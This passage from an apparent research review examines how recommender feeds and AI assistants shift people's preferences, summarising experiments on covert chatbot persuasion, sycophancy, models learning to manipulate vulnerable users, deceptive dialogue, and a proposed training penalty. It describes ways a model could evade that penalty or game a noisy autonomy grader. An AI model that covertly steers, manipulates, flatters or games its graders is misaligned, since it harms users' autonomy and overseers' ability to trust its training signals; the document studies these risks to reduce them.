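A survey answer reflects a person's preferences at the time she answers, including any changes the feed has already caused. Formally, this is close to real-time reward. Suppose the system can show a viewer either a betting clip or the documentary from the earlier example. At first, her chance of clicking on a betting clip is 0.03, and 30% of such clips satisfy her. After the system has shown her 100 of them, she becomes keen, and her chance of clicking rises to 0.12 and the share of clips that satisfy her rises to 80%.

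| | Clicks per showing | Satisfied clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| Betting clip, before the change | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Betting clip, after the change | 0.12 | 0.096 |

A system that counts clicks loses 3 clicks during the 100 showings and recovers them over the next 50. A system that counts satisfied clicks loses 4.5 and needs about 107 more showings to recover them. Using the survey roughly doubles the recovery time, but the shift still produces a net gain after that.

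Most ranking models are myopic, so they have no incentive to start a conversion that takes 100 showings, but companies also choose among models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ranking formula from the launch test, which typically runs for one or two weeks, and from team goals measured over six to twelve months. A company that tries many rankings and keeps those that bring people back may select one that changes tastes. Krueger and colleagues found this kind of effect on their toy news site when they added an outer layer of training.

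The prediction model can weaken the survey further. Meta's model takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so it can correct engagement only where the survey answers differ from it systematically. Kuaishou checked its questionnaire by confirming that satisfied viewers also watched and liked more than usual. That agreement suggests the answers aren't random, but it doesn't help detect a shift that has changed both what people watch and what they say about it.

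YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it doesn't want to recommend them. It has human evaluators judge such content and lets their judgments override satisfaction. This works for false claims, but an evaluator reviewing one accurate video about sports betting can't tell that a viewer has seen 300 like it.

However, the Twitter audit shows that people don't always approve of what holds their attention. Engagement ranking showed users more of the political tweets they were likely to react to, but they said they wanted those tweets less. If a feed changes what someone clicks on before it changes what she approves of, a survey can detect the difference, and the platform can adjust its ranking while she still objects.

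Surveys should be more likely to capture regret if they are delayed. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, when the pull of the feed has worn off. YouTube's 2021 account mentions staying up late to watch random videos, which people may enjoy at the time but regret the next morning. A question about the whole evening would capture that regret, whereas a star rating on each video might not.

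How well a reflective survey catches preference shifts therefore depends largely on how quickly people come to approve of their changed behavior. Dana was glad of her interest in politics but disliked her taste for angry posts. Ranking by a reflective survey could have shown her fewer angry posts, but it would have counted her interest in politics as a success. There is little evidence on how often people approve of such changes. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a research news service called POPROX, found little or no published work that follows users' experience of a recommender over time.

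Satisfaction surveys probably give people real protection against changes they dislike while they are happening, but only weak protection against changes they come to endorse. Current practice doesn't fully use that protection. Kuaishou's team chose to ask about users' immediate experience, rather than their long-term interests and underlying values, because its model aims to predict immediate experience.

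### What a platform would have to add

Suppose surveyed satisfaction with a video feed rises from 60% to 66% under a new policy. The system may have found videos that suit people better, or people may have come to like what it shows them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because both the videos and the viewers may have changed.

Showing the same fixed set of clips to random samples of users on the new policy and a comparison group on the old one can separate changes in taste from changes in the recommendations. If 37% of the new-policy group and 25% of the comparison group are satisfied with the betting clips, the new policy has increased the taste for betting by 12 percentage points, apart from sampling error. The clips go out of date for both groups, so their age should not explain the difference.

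A cheaper check uses the satisfaction model the company already has. It saves a copy of the model in January, together with each user's profile, and has that copy score the videos people see in July:

| | Satisfaction predicted from January profiles | Satisfaction reported in July | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| New policy | 48% | 66% | 18 points |

The extra 13 points under the new policy suggest that people now like things they wouldn't have liked in January. But the old model could also be inaccurate on unfamiliar videos, so the increase is better for flagging a possible preference shift than for measuring one.

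Neither check follows individuals, and ordinary in-feed surveys are far too infrequent to do so. At Kuaishou's rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days. To follow individuals, the company would need a panel of people who agree to answer the same questions regularly. POPROX surveys its readers in a repeating cycle, with one question per topic to keep the surveys short, and its team is investigating whether it needs to pay people to respond.

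Outsiders can do some of this without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a control group and surveys before and after. They report that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. With a seventh of those people on each ranking and two sevenths in the control group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an attitude shift of about 0.09 SD from a single ranking. A platform could run the same comparison on millions of people and would also have a record of every slate they saw.

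## Measuring shifts caused by conversations with language models

A recommender influences people mainly through what it shows them, while a chatbot can also give them facts and reasons. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city. If the assistant tells him that rents are higher there, he may turn the job down even though he cares about money as much as before. If it keeps bringing up his career, he may start to care more about it. Only the second is a change in preference, but both affect his choice and can happen in the same conversation.

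To separate changes in a user's beliefs from changes in their preferences, a researcher has to ask about both, for example how much the user expects to have left after rent and how much they care about earning more. Otherwise a penalty on preference shifts would also discourage the assistant from telling people true things that change their plans.

An assistant's actions are also harder to describe than a slate. A recommender picks from a catalog, so a log can record what it showed and what else was available, but an assistant composes each reply from a practically unlimited number of possibilities. This rules out the random slate that Carroll and colleagues used as their main baseline. A string of random words wouldn't be advice, and a reply drawn at random from those a model might give would still have whatever leaning the model acquired in training.

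### The basic estimate and its baseline

Suppose a survey scores how highly people rank personal ambition, from 0 to 100. The average rises from 50 to 58 among people who talk with the assistant, and from 50 to 53 in a comparison group. The induced shift is

(58 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 5 points

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as answering the same survey twice. What the remaining 5 points mean depends on what the comparison group did. In this invented example, the assistant's group always moves by 8 points:

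| Comparison group | Its change | Induced shift | What the shift includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 50 to 51 | 7 | Thinking about the topic, new information and the exchange itself |
| Conversation about something else | 50 to 52 | 6 | The same, without the effect of chatting as such |
| Same information as fixed text | 50 to 53 | 5 | The exchange and what it emphasizes |
| Human adviser | 50 to 57 | 1 | Whatever the assistant does differently from a person |

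Comparing against no conversation, which seems the most natural baseline, has the same weakness as comparing a feed against a blank screen. Without the assistant, the man would probably have searched the web or asked a friend.

A neutral conversation can be about another topic or present both sides of the same one. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no detectable difference between a balanced three-minute chat about a policy and no chat. A balanced chat is therefore a promising baseline, at least for a single answer given straight afterwards, though their interval still allows the odds of a given answer to differ by about a quarter.

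Comparing a conversation with a fixed text isolates the effect of the exchange only if both contain the same information. People ask follow-up questions in conversation, so they often learn things the text leaves out.

For a company that wants to replace a human adviser with a language model, the right comparison is between the model and a human adviser. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. The closest is an experiment in which GPT-4 persuaded people more effectively than human debaters did when it had personal information about them. It is an imperfect substitute because debaters try to win, which a good adviser usually doesn't do.

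A company about to update its assistant can use the current version as the baseline, just as it would use the old policy for a feed.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

*Deflecting the Value Compass* uses fixed text as its baseline. The researchers recruited 200 US adults online and assigned 50 each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or the comparison group. Participants worked through three real dilemmas from Reddit, about a job offer, a family conflict and moving out of the family home. Each dilemma pitted personal interests against obligations to others. For each, they wrote advice to the person facing it, then filled in a values questionnaire.

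Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups discussed it with a model for up to ten minutes. The model's instructions were to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The comparison group read roughly 350 words of AI-written considerations in the same interface.

The researchers used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with various goals and asks respondents how similar each one is to them, from 1 to 6. They split its 57 descriptions into three sets, so nobody rated the same description twice. They subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who rates everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything a 3. The main score was the weight on personal goals, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight on social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

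| Model | Extra shift toward personal goals | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. People rated the descriptions slightly higher overall, but their ratings for concern for others did not rise as much. They did not report caring much less about others.

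All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, so averaging over several companies' assistants would not produce a neutral baseline. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the effect of talking with a model can't be separated from the effect of having more time to think.

After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. The typical session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift faded quickly. About a third of the narrowing of the gap between the groups came from the comparison group, whose score kept rising. With 50 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.26 points, so the study could have missed a lasting shift half the size of the original.

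A brief shift in preferences can still matter if someone acts on it. A man who accepts a job during a conversation will live with that decision long after his priorities have returned to normal.

### Five-minute chats about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a shift that lasted much longer. In their experiment, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each scenario, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

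In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated everything once more:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
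| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved slightly further in the two weeks after the chats, but not significantly. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing and no less likable than the neutral one. The persuasive chatbot had an inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

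The size of the effect is hard to judge because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone whose usual view is about 6 might answer 8 one day and 6 the next. The average for the neutral rounds combined high and low first ratings, so these movements could cancel out. The safest comparison is with neutral rounds grouped by first rating in the same way. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

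The neutral chats also gave people no reason to think about the scenario again, so the measured shift includes the effect of thinking about it for five more minutes. A balanced conversation about the same scenario would have been a better baseline.

The paper suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But the experiment did not test conversations with human partners, and conforming to a group differs from hearing arguments for five minutes.

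The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Teng and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade and asked participants about the same eight cases each time, so people may have remembered their revised verdicts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* used a new dilemma and new questions each time. The longer-lasting effect that Teng and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that people changed their verdicts on particular cases, but weaker evidence that their values changed.

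### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The best evidence about longer use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered US voters to use it. After four weeks with the unmodified chatbot, some participants received a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. The rest kept the unmodified version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive chat about basic income.

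An earlier test on the same platform asked people to discuss social media with an assistant that was either positive about it or balanced.

| Test | Comparison | Shift toward the side argued |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | Unmodified assistant | 0.034 SD |
| One openly persuasive chat | Chat about autumn | 0.36 SD |
| Assigned discussion of social media | Balanced discussion | 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD three weeks later |

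The covert shift was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.07 SD. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the effect was growing.

One reason for the gap is that the topic rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. But rarity explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did in the open chat, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what the experiment found. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

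Even so, the covert group was slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The experiment covered only one policy, basic income, and the instructions were deliberately restrained. It also measured only the added effect of the secret instructions. If both versions of the assistant made people more individualistic, as the thinking partners briefly did, detecting that shift would require a third group with no assistant.

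Other trials lasting weeks have mostly studied social effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several, including a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. In that trial, people who spent longer chatting were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Since people largely decide how long to chat, loneliness may have led them to chat longer.

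Most of these experiments also rely on what people say in surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizable effects on behavior too, but warns that effects on attitudes don't always match effects on actions.

### How far advice follows the model's own position

Testing a model's text is much cheaper than running an eight-week trial. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) do this carefully in *Advising or Convincing?*. They asked six models 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI.

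They first made each model choose a side, which they treated as its own position. In fresh conversations, a user then described the question, said which way she was leaning and asked for help thinking it through. One version of the user leaned toward the model's side and another leaned away. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4, where 4 means full support for the model's side.

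If a is the score when the user agrees with the model and b the score when she disagrees, then

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always backs the user scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. When users asked Grok about large-scale cancellation of student debt, it argued against cancellation whichever way they leaned. Two such replies score 4 and 4, so the own influence is 4 and the ask influence is 0. Replies that scored 3 and −1 would give an own influence of 1 and an ask influence of 2.

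These are the averages for the public policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Three of the models mostly supported the user's existing view, two usually reached no conclusion, and Grok gave its own position about as much weight as the user's. Every model promoted its own position more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy questions.

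A common test of political balance is to ask a model to argue for a given side. All six models passed, arguing either side at nearly full strength. The test therefore provides little information about how a model gives advice.

Models argued one-sidedly against the user's view in 46% of replies to users who disagreed with the model's choice, and in 16% of replies to users who agreed with it. Models seldom told users that they had a position of their own, and 85% of these one-sided replies did not mention one.

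### Why a leaning in the text is not yet a shift

None of those 220 questions involved a human participant. A model's leaning can change someone's preferences only if the topic comes up, the leaning appears in that particular reply, and the person accepts it and keeps the new view. The basic income experiment shows how much of the effect can be lost across these steps.

In a study of 1,523 US participants, Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether models' political leanings shift the views of people who talk to them. For each of four political topics, they picked the models whose answers to survey questions leaned furthest left or right, and had participants discuss a policy with one of them. When the models talked naturally, participants ended up no closer to the models' positions (a difference of −0.2 percentage points). Instructing the models to argue a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

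Unsteered chats ended on the side of the model's measured leaning only half the time, as expected by chance. The leaning may have been too weak in those conversations to influence anybody, so the result doesn't show that people would resist a clearly expressed leaning.

Text measures can also miss real shifts. The thinking partners in *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommended nothing, yet people's priorities moved. A judge looking for support for one side might well have scored those partners near zero. Low own influence isn't necessarily safe either. A user who leans slightly toward quitting her job may become certain after an assistant gives her five more reasons. The assistant would then have caused a shift even though its own influence was 0.

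Scores for steering are therefore most useful for choosing what to test on people. If an update raises a model's "own influence" score on moral questions from 1 to 2, the company has good reason to run an experiment, but nobody knows how many points that increase would shift a person's answers on a rating scale.

### Simulated conversation partners

A language model can also play the user, which makes long conversations easier to study. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) generated 2,850 ten-turn conversations. They instructed the simulated user to press for one value, such as security, and steered the assistant toward the same value or an opposing one, such as self-direction. When the values were opposed, the one the assistant already favored usually prevailed. Effects that looked strong in the first few turns often faded or reversed.

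This is evidence that a score from a single reply may not hold for a whole conversation. But it measures the assistant's values, not the user's. A simulated user instructed to keep pressing for security can't show whether a real person would have given way.

A researcher could instead give the simulated user a set of preferences, let her talk freely and survey her afterwards. None of the human experiments above compared simulated users' answers with those of real people. In the shopping simulations, the large general-purpose models overestimated the difference between the two rankings, which is a reason for caution. Language models also tend to be agreeable, which could make simulated users too easy to persuade.

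Researchers can now check simulators against the human experiments. A good simulator should reproduce the 0.36 SD shift from one open chat about basic income, the 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of covert arguments, and the lack of any detectable shift from unsteered political chats. A simulator that predicts a large shift in all three cases would be useless for judging a new assistant, even if its conversations sounded natural.

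### What carries over from recommenders

**The choice model** carries over least well to conversations, because the logit formula needs a list of items to choose from and a conversation has none. In principle, a language model could estimate how likely a person with given preferences is to send each message, and Bayes' rule would then work as before. But messages are poor evidence of preferences. A student who asks for the best case against immigration may be writing an essay, and most conversations don't touch on the preference in question. Surveys and fixed test choices therefore matter even more here than for feeds.

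Learning from data how preferences change also works well as an approach for language models, where simple assumptions are just as risky. In the social media test, the shift fell from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks, or by about 16% a week if it faded at a constant rate. If people had one such conversation every week and the effects added up, the total shift would eventually exceed 1 SD. The eight-week experiment found no build-up, though its covert arguments were much weaker. To learn how shifts actually build up and fade, a company would have to assign versions of its assistant at random and survey the same people repeatedly.

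It would also need a compact description of each reply, such as which considerations it raises and how much space it gives each one. This may be feasible, because in *Deflecting the Value Compass* each model's replies to different people were much more alike than the messages those people wrote.

**Counterfactual replay.** Sending a user's opening message to a different model shows how the text of the first reply would change. Aldahoul and colleagues sent the opening questions of real political conversations to five newer models, and judges rated all five sets of replies as more liberal on balance than the original replies. After the first reply, a real user would have responded differently to each model, so a longer replay needs a simulated user.

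Velez and colleagues tested whether replay can also predict changes in people. Before the covert phase, they reran each participant's earlier conversations under the secret instructions and counted how often the assistant would have brought up basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted mentions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift more.

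## Limiting preference shifts in the training of language models

Developers usually train assistants on ratings of their replies. A rating measures how much someone liked a reply, but not whether the reply changed what the user wants. If developers could predict that change, they could subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as with recommenders. The penalty below is only a design. A search of work up to early December 2026 found no language model trained with such a penalty.

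### A design for a penalty

1. Give a simulated user some beliefs and preferences, and ask a survey question about one of the preferences.
2. Let the assistant talk with the simulated user. Then ask the question again, in a copy of the conversation that the assistant never sees.
3. Put the same simulated user through a baseline conversation, such as a balanced discussion of the same facts, and ask again.
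4. Subtract the change under the baseline from the change under the assistant.
5. Reduce the assistant's reward if the difference exceeds an allowance.

If the user's answers are s₀ and s₁ before and after talking with the assistant, and b₀ and b₁ before and after the baseline conversation, then

shift = |(s₁ − s₀) − (b₁ − b₀)|

reward = H − λ × max(0, shift − a)

H is a rating of the reply's helpfulness, a is the allowance, and λ is the price of each point above it.

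Suppose the man who asks whether to accept a better-paid job in another city takes a survey that scores, from 0 to 100, how much he values his career over living near his friends. He starts at 50, and the baseline conversation would move him to 52. The allowance is 5 points and λ is 0.1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | His score afterwards | Shift | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive: keeps returning to his career | 8.6 | 70 | 18 | 7.3 |
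| Balanced: sets out both sides | 8.0 | 54 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Evasive: says it's a personal decision | 3.0 | 50 | 2 | 3.0 |

The penalty lowers the persuasive reply's score from 8.6 to 7.3, while the balanced reply's score stays at 8.0. The balanced reply would score higher at any λ above about 0.05.

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty of the same form for chatbots that mirror their users' emotions. It suggests a λ of 0.1 and applies the penalty only to emotional similarity above 0.3, so that the penalty doesn't push the model to become cold or hostile. These values are theoretical starting points.

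The simulated user is the hardest part to build. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) shows that language models only told to play a person fail to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. It proposes a simulated person with an explicit network of beliefs that each message updates. A developer would have to extend this model to preferences and check it against surveys of real users.

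### A penalty on false beliefs

The closest method that researchers have used in training penalizes an assistant for misleading a simulated listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had a model play a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, and the penalty depended on how much further from the truth the conversation had moved them.

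On a scale from 0 to 1, the belief score was 0.11 for the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model of similar size. Task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A model trained with a different method, for task success alone, also scored 0.40, so the penalty may not have caused the lower task success. Supervised training on filtered conversations cut the belief score to 0.25 while keeping task success at 0.52.

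Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a measure that counts any change in belief, but they preferred to measure distance from the truth, for a reason that matters for the design above. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a house has a garage, and an honest seller lowers this to 10% because there isn't one. Counting any change in belief would treat this shift of 0.7 as deception, while measuring distance from the truth would treat it as an improvement of 0.7.

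Correcting a false belief is often the purpose of a conversation, so a penalty on all change would count against some of an assistant's best replies. The design uses a baseline conversation because preferences have no true value to compare with. If the baseline includes the same corrections, the penalty excludes preference changes that follow from them. The survey question can also hold the facts fixed, for example by asking the man how much he would value the job if rents were equal in both cities.

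The same methods can train a model to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes a simulated person's beliefs during a conversation and rewards the model for changing those beliefs, which worked substantially better than rewarding only the final outcome. This suggests that tracking beliefs can provide a usable training signal, but a company could turn a penalty on influence into a reward by reversing its sign.

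### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to collect ratings later, once the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this. The assistant advises a simulated shopper, who decides whether to buy. A separate model then works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs, and the evaluator rates the advice after that. Because the assistant's words don't affect the simulated outcome, the assistant gains less from raising false hopes.

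They tested the result on 200 people, who had to find products that met a stated requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

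The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they would have given a developer no warning of the difference.

However, the experiment assigned participants their requirements, and the theory behind the method also assumes that preferences are fixed. Hindsight therefore protects people from false expectations, but it does not protect them from preference changes that they come to endorse, and neither do satisfaction surveys.

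Real ratings show a similar limit, because people can penalize influence only after they recognize it as harmful. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs were rated positively more often than average. Those in which users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values were rated positively less often than average, and these users often expressed regret.

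### Rewards for balance and for leaving decisions to users

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for treating opposing political subjects alike. For each training topic, they generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge places the model's answer between them on a five-point scale, and the midpoint receives the highest reward.

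A model trained only for this balance learns to hedge and refuse, so the team multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score. An answer has to do well on both to score well overall. The team also rewarded helpfulness directly on a separate set of prompts. Training on about 1,000 prompts in all raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for even treatment from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The team used different judges for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one judge's quirks.

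The training covered single replies, and the tests didn't measure whether readers' views moved less. The midpoint also depends on the two sample answers, so if the left-leaning sample is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint will lean left.

Rewarding an assistant for leaving decisions to the user is less developed. The nearest trained examples are the coding assistants that leave design choices to the programmer. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether ordinary training would have this effect by accident. The researchers took 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over someone's judgment and sampled 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed how often the assistant took over. (A preference model predicts which reply people would prefer, and developers use it as a reward.)

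A reward for respecting autonomy would need a reliable grader, and the one in that study was noisy. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained on that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them.

### Training against agreement

Standard training can teach a model to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used public reward models to score replies that either agreed with users' false claims or corrected them. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

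They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from adding to this agreement:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

β is how strongly training pushes toward high rewards, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) over replies that agree with a false claim and replies that correct it. Suppose a model agrees with half of all false claims before this training, β is 1, m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 2. Training would raise its agreement to 60%. A penalty of 0.41 on each agreeing reply would keep agreement at 50%, but wouldn't remove the agreement that existed before training.

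The paper doesn't test this exact penalty, though it cites earlier work in which a simpler version reduced agreement. The penalty applies only to false claims, so it doesn't cover a user who wants support for a career choice. It also needs an agreement detector, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by choosing facts selectively.

Reducing agreement can also make a model less likely to accept valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed their answers when a user or a credible source contradicted them, correctly in half of the cases.

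| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 scored much better on deference to users, but it also rejected most of what credible sources told it. Similarly, instructing a single model not to agree with users also made it less willing to accept reliable corrections. A developer who penalizes agreement should therefore also test whether the model still changes its answers when given good reasons.

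### How the baseline can prevent evasion and flattery

The design above could cause the same problems if the developer chose the wrong baseline. Suppose she uses no conversation as the baseline and sets the allowance to zero. The man stays at 50 without a conversation, so the balanced reply counts as a shift of 4 and the evasive reply as none. If λ is above 1.25, the evasive reply scores higher.

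That baseline can also reward agreement. Suppose another user already values her career at 90. A reply that agrees with her moves her to 92, while one that raises good objections moves her to 80. Compared with no conversation, the agreeing reply has a shift of 2 and the challenging one has a shift of 10. If the baseline is instead a balanced conversation that would have taken her to 82, the shifts are 10 and 2, and the agreeing reply gets the larger penalty.

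A balanced conversation is therefore the better baseline, but someone has to write it or choose a model to produce it, and any leaning it contains becomes the standard for everyone. The developer could have people with opposing views review a sample of baseline conversations, then test with real users whether the conversations consistently shift opinion in one direction.

### What the simulated user misses

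An assistant trained with this penalty has an incentive to influence people in ways that the simulated user doesn't register. For example, it might change the order in which it says things. Phan and colleagues point out that praise followed by criticism leaves a different impression from the same criticism followed by praise. They list 38 such techniques. If the simulated user responded only to the facts, the assistant could use ordering to influence real people without incurring the penalty.

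Using several simulated users might help. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade one other model, and it also became more persuasive to two others. So what a model learns from one simulated listener can carry over to different ones. But all three listeners were language models, which may share blind spots that people don't have. The developer still needs to test the trained assistant on people, with questions kept out of training.

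Personalization makes preference shifts harder to limit because an assistant can use what it knows about someone to influence her as well as to help her. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on one benchmark. She acknowledges the risks of manipulation and of locking in people's values, but argues that developers can manage them by personalizing within fixed safety limits.

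An assistant may also learn to manipulate only the people who are easiest to manipulate. In Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the population, and behaved well with everyone else. Averaging the shift across conversations could hide harm to so few people, but the formula above applies the allowance to each conversation before averaging. This works only if the simulated population includes vulnerable people, so a developer should add them deliberately.

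### Developers' rules and tests

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or undermining human autonomy. On contested questions, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

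The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec had more sweeping defaults, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. One was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which, read literally, would rule out even honest persuasion. The newer wording mostly covers how and why a model influences people, and sets no limit on how much a conversation may change someone's mind.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) describes Anthropic's published test of political even-handedness, in which a judge compares a model's replies to requests from opposing sides of an issue and rates each reply for refusal and hedging. OpenAI's published evaluation, according to Phan and colleagues, scores single replies for five kinds of bias.

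These tests examine the text of replies, not its effect on readers. They can also miss steering that appears only when people ask for advice, as Pradhan and colleagues found. A neutral reply also doesn't show that a model has no position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually avoided a verdict on public policy, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

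### Limiting the method or the amount

Developers could limit only how an assistant influences people, by forbidding deception, pressure and hidden steering. This fits the view that a change of values is legitimate if it comes about in the right way. A good argument could then change someone's mind completely without penalty. Developers can check whether the assistant follows many of these rules from the text, without predicting anyone's preferences.

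Some of the rules look achievable. Among replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view of its own in 42%, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9% and Grok 4.6 in 1%. The gap suggests that developers could train models to disclose their views, though disclosure may not reduce influence much. Pradhan and colleagues cite research which found that telling people a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its effect on them.

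The argument for also limiting the amount of influence is that it can be large without breaking any rule. Phan and colleagues note that each slanted phrase may be defensible alone, with the bias visible only across many replies. The thinking partners that recommended nothing still temporarily shifted people's priorities. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, so developers should govern such a system's overall effect on what people come to want.

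Limiting how much a model may shift preferences has a serious drawback: the limit treats good and bad arguments alike. If applied to beliefs, it would make errors harder to correct. It also lets the developer decide how much people may change. These objections are strongest when the limit applies to one person who asked for help rethinking her life, and weaker when an assistant is moving a whole population in the same direction on a question with no right answer.

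The design's allowance would miss that kind of drift. If an assistant moved every user 3 points toward valuing career over friends, each shift would be within the allowance of 5 and the total penalty would be zero. A developer could also penalize the average shift across all users, with shifts in opposite directions canceling out. She could then give individuals a generous allowance and set a much tighter limit on the average. Rules against deception and pressure would still apply to every conversation, however small its effect.
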